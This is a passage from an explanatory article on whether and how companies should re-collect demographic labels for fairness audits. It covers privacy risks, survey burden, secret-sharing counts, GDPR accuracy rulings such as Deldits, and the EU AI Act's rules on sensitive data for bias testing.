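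Keeping every answer with its date leaves all three choices open, but it can expose more about a person than keeping one answer does. Anyone who opens the file and sees "man, 2015; woman, 2019" in Maria's row can tell that she is transgender. A company can reduce this risk by keeping only the current label in the personnel file and storing the label that applied to each past decision in a separate file, without names, that few people can open. Once an audit is finished, the company can often keep just the totals, such as 80 promotions among 400 men, and delete the rows.

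### The case against asking again

Every new round of collection creates another copy of data that can be used to harm people. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that government agencies increasingly request and obtain data that companies collect, and that labels such as immigration status can lead to detention or deportation. Removing names doesn't always protect people, since those in small groups are easier to identify from the rest of their record. These risks can also make people withhold information. For example, users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

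Data can also be used for a purpose that nobody agreed to. The US government built a tool called PATTERN from prisoners' demographic and criminal records to assess their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to decide who could leave federal prison for home confinement during the pandemic.

Repeated surveys tire people, and the burden falls more heavily on small groups. In the company that asked 400 people from each group, a member of B had a 40 percent chance of getting the form, compared with 4 percent for a member of A. If the company drew a new sample every year for five years, about 92 percent of B would get the form at least once, compared with about 20 percent of A. This imbalance is statistically necessary, but people in the small group may well experience it as surveillance, and McCullough and Villeneuve list such oversampling as a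 risk.

Some critics also argue that counting people repeatedly makes the categories more rigid. Once people know what puts them in a group, they may start to interpret their own behaviour in terms of that group, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". Andrus and Villeneuve think this effect matters less when a company collects labels only to test for unequal treatment than when it uses them to decide what people see. They add that some scholars regard queer identities as always in the process of becoming, which would make any lasting label inaccurate.

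The last objection applies more to asking once than to asking again. A company that records a person's gender in 2015 and never asks again treats gender as permanent, while asking every year at least lets the person give a different answer. In Brazil, official counting has gone along with more fluid answers, which also suggests that counting doesn't always fix people in one category. Repeated counting can still entrench the list of options, even if it doesn't entrench individual answers. A free-text box would help, as would giving the people labelled a say in the options, but the answers would then be harder to compare from one round to the next.

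Andrus and Villeneuve have a more basic worry, which better labels can't remove. The company that collects the data also chooses the definition of fairness, so it can adjust its system until it scores well without treating anyone better. A company that wouldn't change anything whatever the result has no good reason to ask people for this data.

### Asking without seeing the answers

Privacy is the easiest objection to answer, because a company can count a group without learning who is in it. Andrus and Villeneuve describe methods that keep each label encrypted while a computer adds up the totals. In a simple version, each person has the value 1 if they are in group B and 0 if they are not. Their phone splits that value into two random-looking numbers whose sum ends in 001 or 000, such as 637 and 364 for a member of B. It sends one number to the company and the other to an outside auditor,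 and neither can learn the person's group from its number alone. The company and the auditor each add up the numbers they received, and the last three digits of their combined total are the number of people in B, as long as it is under 1,000. If someone's group changes, their phone sends new numbers for the next count, and neither side can tell that anything changed.

Other methods protect people by adding random noise or merging small categories, but these make data on small groups even less accurate. Random noise of up to 10 in either direction barely changes a count of 4,000 but can change a count of 20 by half. McCullough and Villeneuve suggest interviews or focus groups for groups that are too small to analyse safely.

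Andrus and Villeneuve favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee holds the labels and decides who may use them, and cooperatives that the members run themselves. Both are meant to give people a say over the categories and what the labels are used for, which encryption doesn't do. They doubt that many will form unless something outside the companies forces the change, although Meta and Airbnb have begun to explore using third parties to hold such data.

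McCullough and Villeneuve's guidelines take a more modest approach that any company could adopt. They recommend that companies get active consent that expires, keep checking with people that their labels are accurate, and destroy the data as soon as the agreed use ends. The expiry date also sets a schedule for collecting labels again. If consent lapses after two years, the company has to ask again or delete the label, even for gender among adults, where the error formula would allow twenty years. McCullough and Villeneuve also warn that a company that destroys its data too early will have to bother people again.

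### European law on correcting a label

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) summarises the most important ruling on identity labels, the *Deldits* judgment of March 2025.

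Hungary granted an Iranian refugee asylum in 2014 because of their transgender identity, based on medical certificates stating that the refugee was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum register still recorded the refugee as female. When the refugee asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because there was no proof of surgery. The court ruled that the authority must correct the entry if it is inaccurate, and that it may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but not for proof of surgery. Hungary also couldn't justify the refusal by its lack of a legal procedure for recognising a change of gender.

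The court judges accuracy by the purpose for which an authority collected the data. If the register was meant to identify the person, "gender" would seem to mean the gender they live in. This reasoning probably also applies to a company's files. A personnel record that managers use every day should show Maria as a woman, while a sealed record of how managers saw her in a 2016 promotion round can accurately say "man". FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) also covers the part of the same right that lets people complete a record with a supplementary statement. Maria could add a dated note to the 2016 record and leave the original entry unchanged. *Deldits* doesn't settle her case, however, because the refugee's entry was already wrong when the authority made it.

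Hungary's highest court has since refused a woman's request to change her "sex" entry in the national address register from male to female (Szabó 2026, *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*). The court reasoned that the register copies its entries from birth records, so the entry means sex at birth and was not inaccurate. Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer and plans to take the case to Hungary's Constitutional Court, replies that officials use the register to identify people in daily life and that it could record gender as well as sex at birth. His point about identification fits the reasoning in *Deldits* well. The two sides disagree about what the entry means and what it is for, and an employer can avoid the same dispute by writing down both next to the column.

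EU law also limits what companies can ask people. According to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-394/23 Mousse*, the EU's Court of Justice found in January 2025 that a railway company did not need its customers' titles to sell them tickets, because it could greet everyone in neutral terms. A company that wants gender labels for a fairness test therefore needs to have that purpose from the start.

### The AI Act and sensitive labels

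Race, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to the GDPR's "special categories", which companies may use only on narrow grounds. Gender and age are not on the list of these categories reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

The EU's AI Act already let developers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, use sensitive data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use them. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, data protection authorities had asked for the permission to stay limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that limit.

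ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* gives the conditions. Three of them bear directly on collecting labels again:

- The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It may not pass the labels to other parties.
- It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The deletion rule pushes European companies to ask people for their labels each time they run a test. A company that wants to compare 2026 with 2029 can keep the group totals from 2026, but probably not the individual race labels. The ban on sharing labels is also hard to reconcile with the outside trustee that Andrus and Villeneuve recommend. A company could instead rely on explicit consent, which the GDPR also accepts, but employees' consent is doubtful when they fear the consequences of refusing.

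The permission to collect labels came before the duty to test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for hiring tools and similar high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. For the newly included systems and users, the amendment creates no duty to test.

The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on a wider reform on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the present definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament has had more trouble agreeing. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused after a split in its largest party group.

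### The United States

In the United States, an executive order issued on 20 January 2025 required federal forms that ask for a person's sex to offer male and female and barred them from asking for gender identity. Employers therefore lose an outside benchmark for their own data. If 0.5 percent of a company's staff say they are transgender, the company can't easily tell whether that figure is accurate or low because some people were reluctant to answer.

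The order binds federal agencies, so a private company can still ask its own staff. But Andrus and Villeneuve note that in some fields the law forbids companies to ask people for a sensitive label, though it allows companies to use one. Companies in those fields infer labels instead, and can update them only when newer census tables come out.
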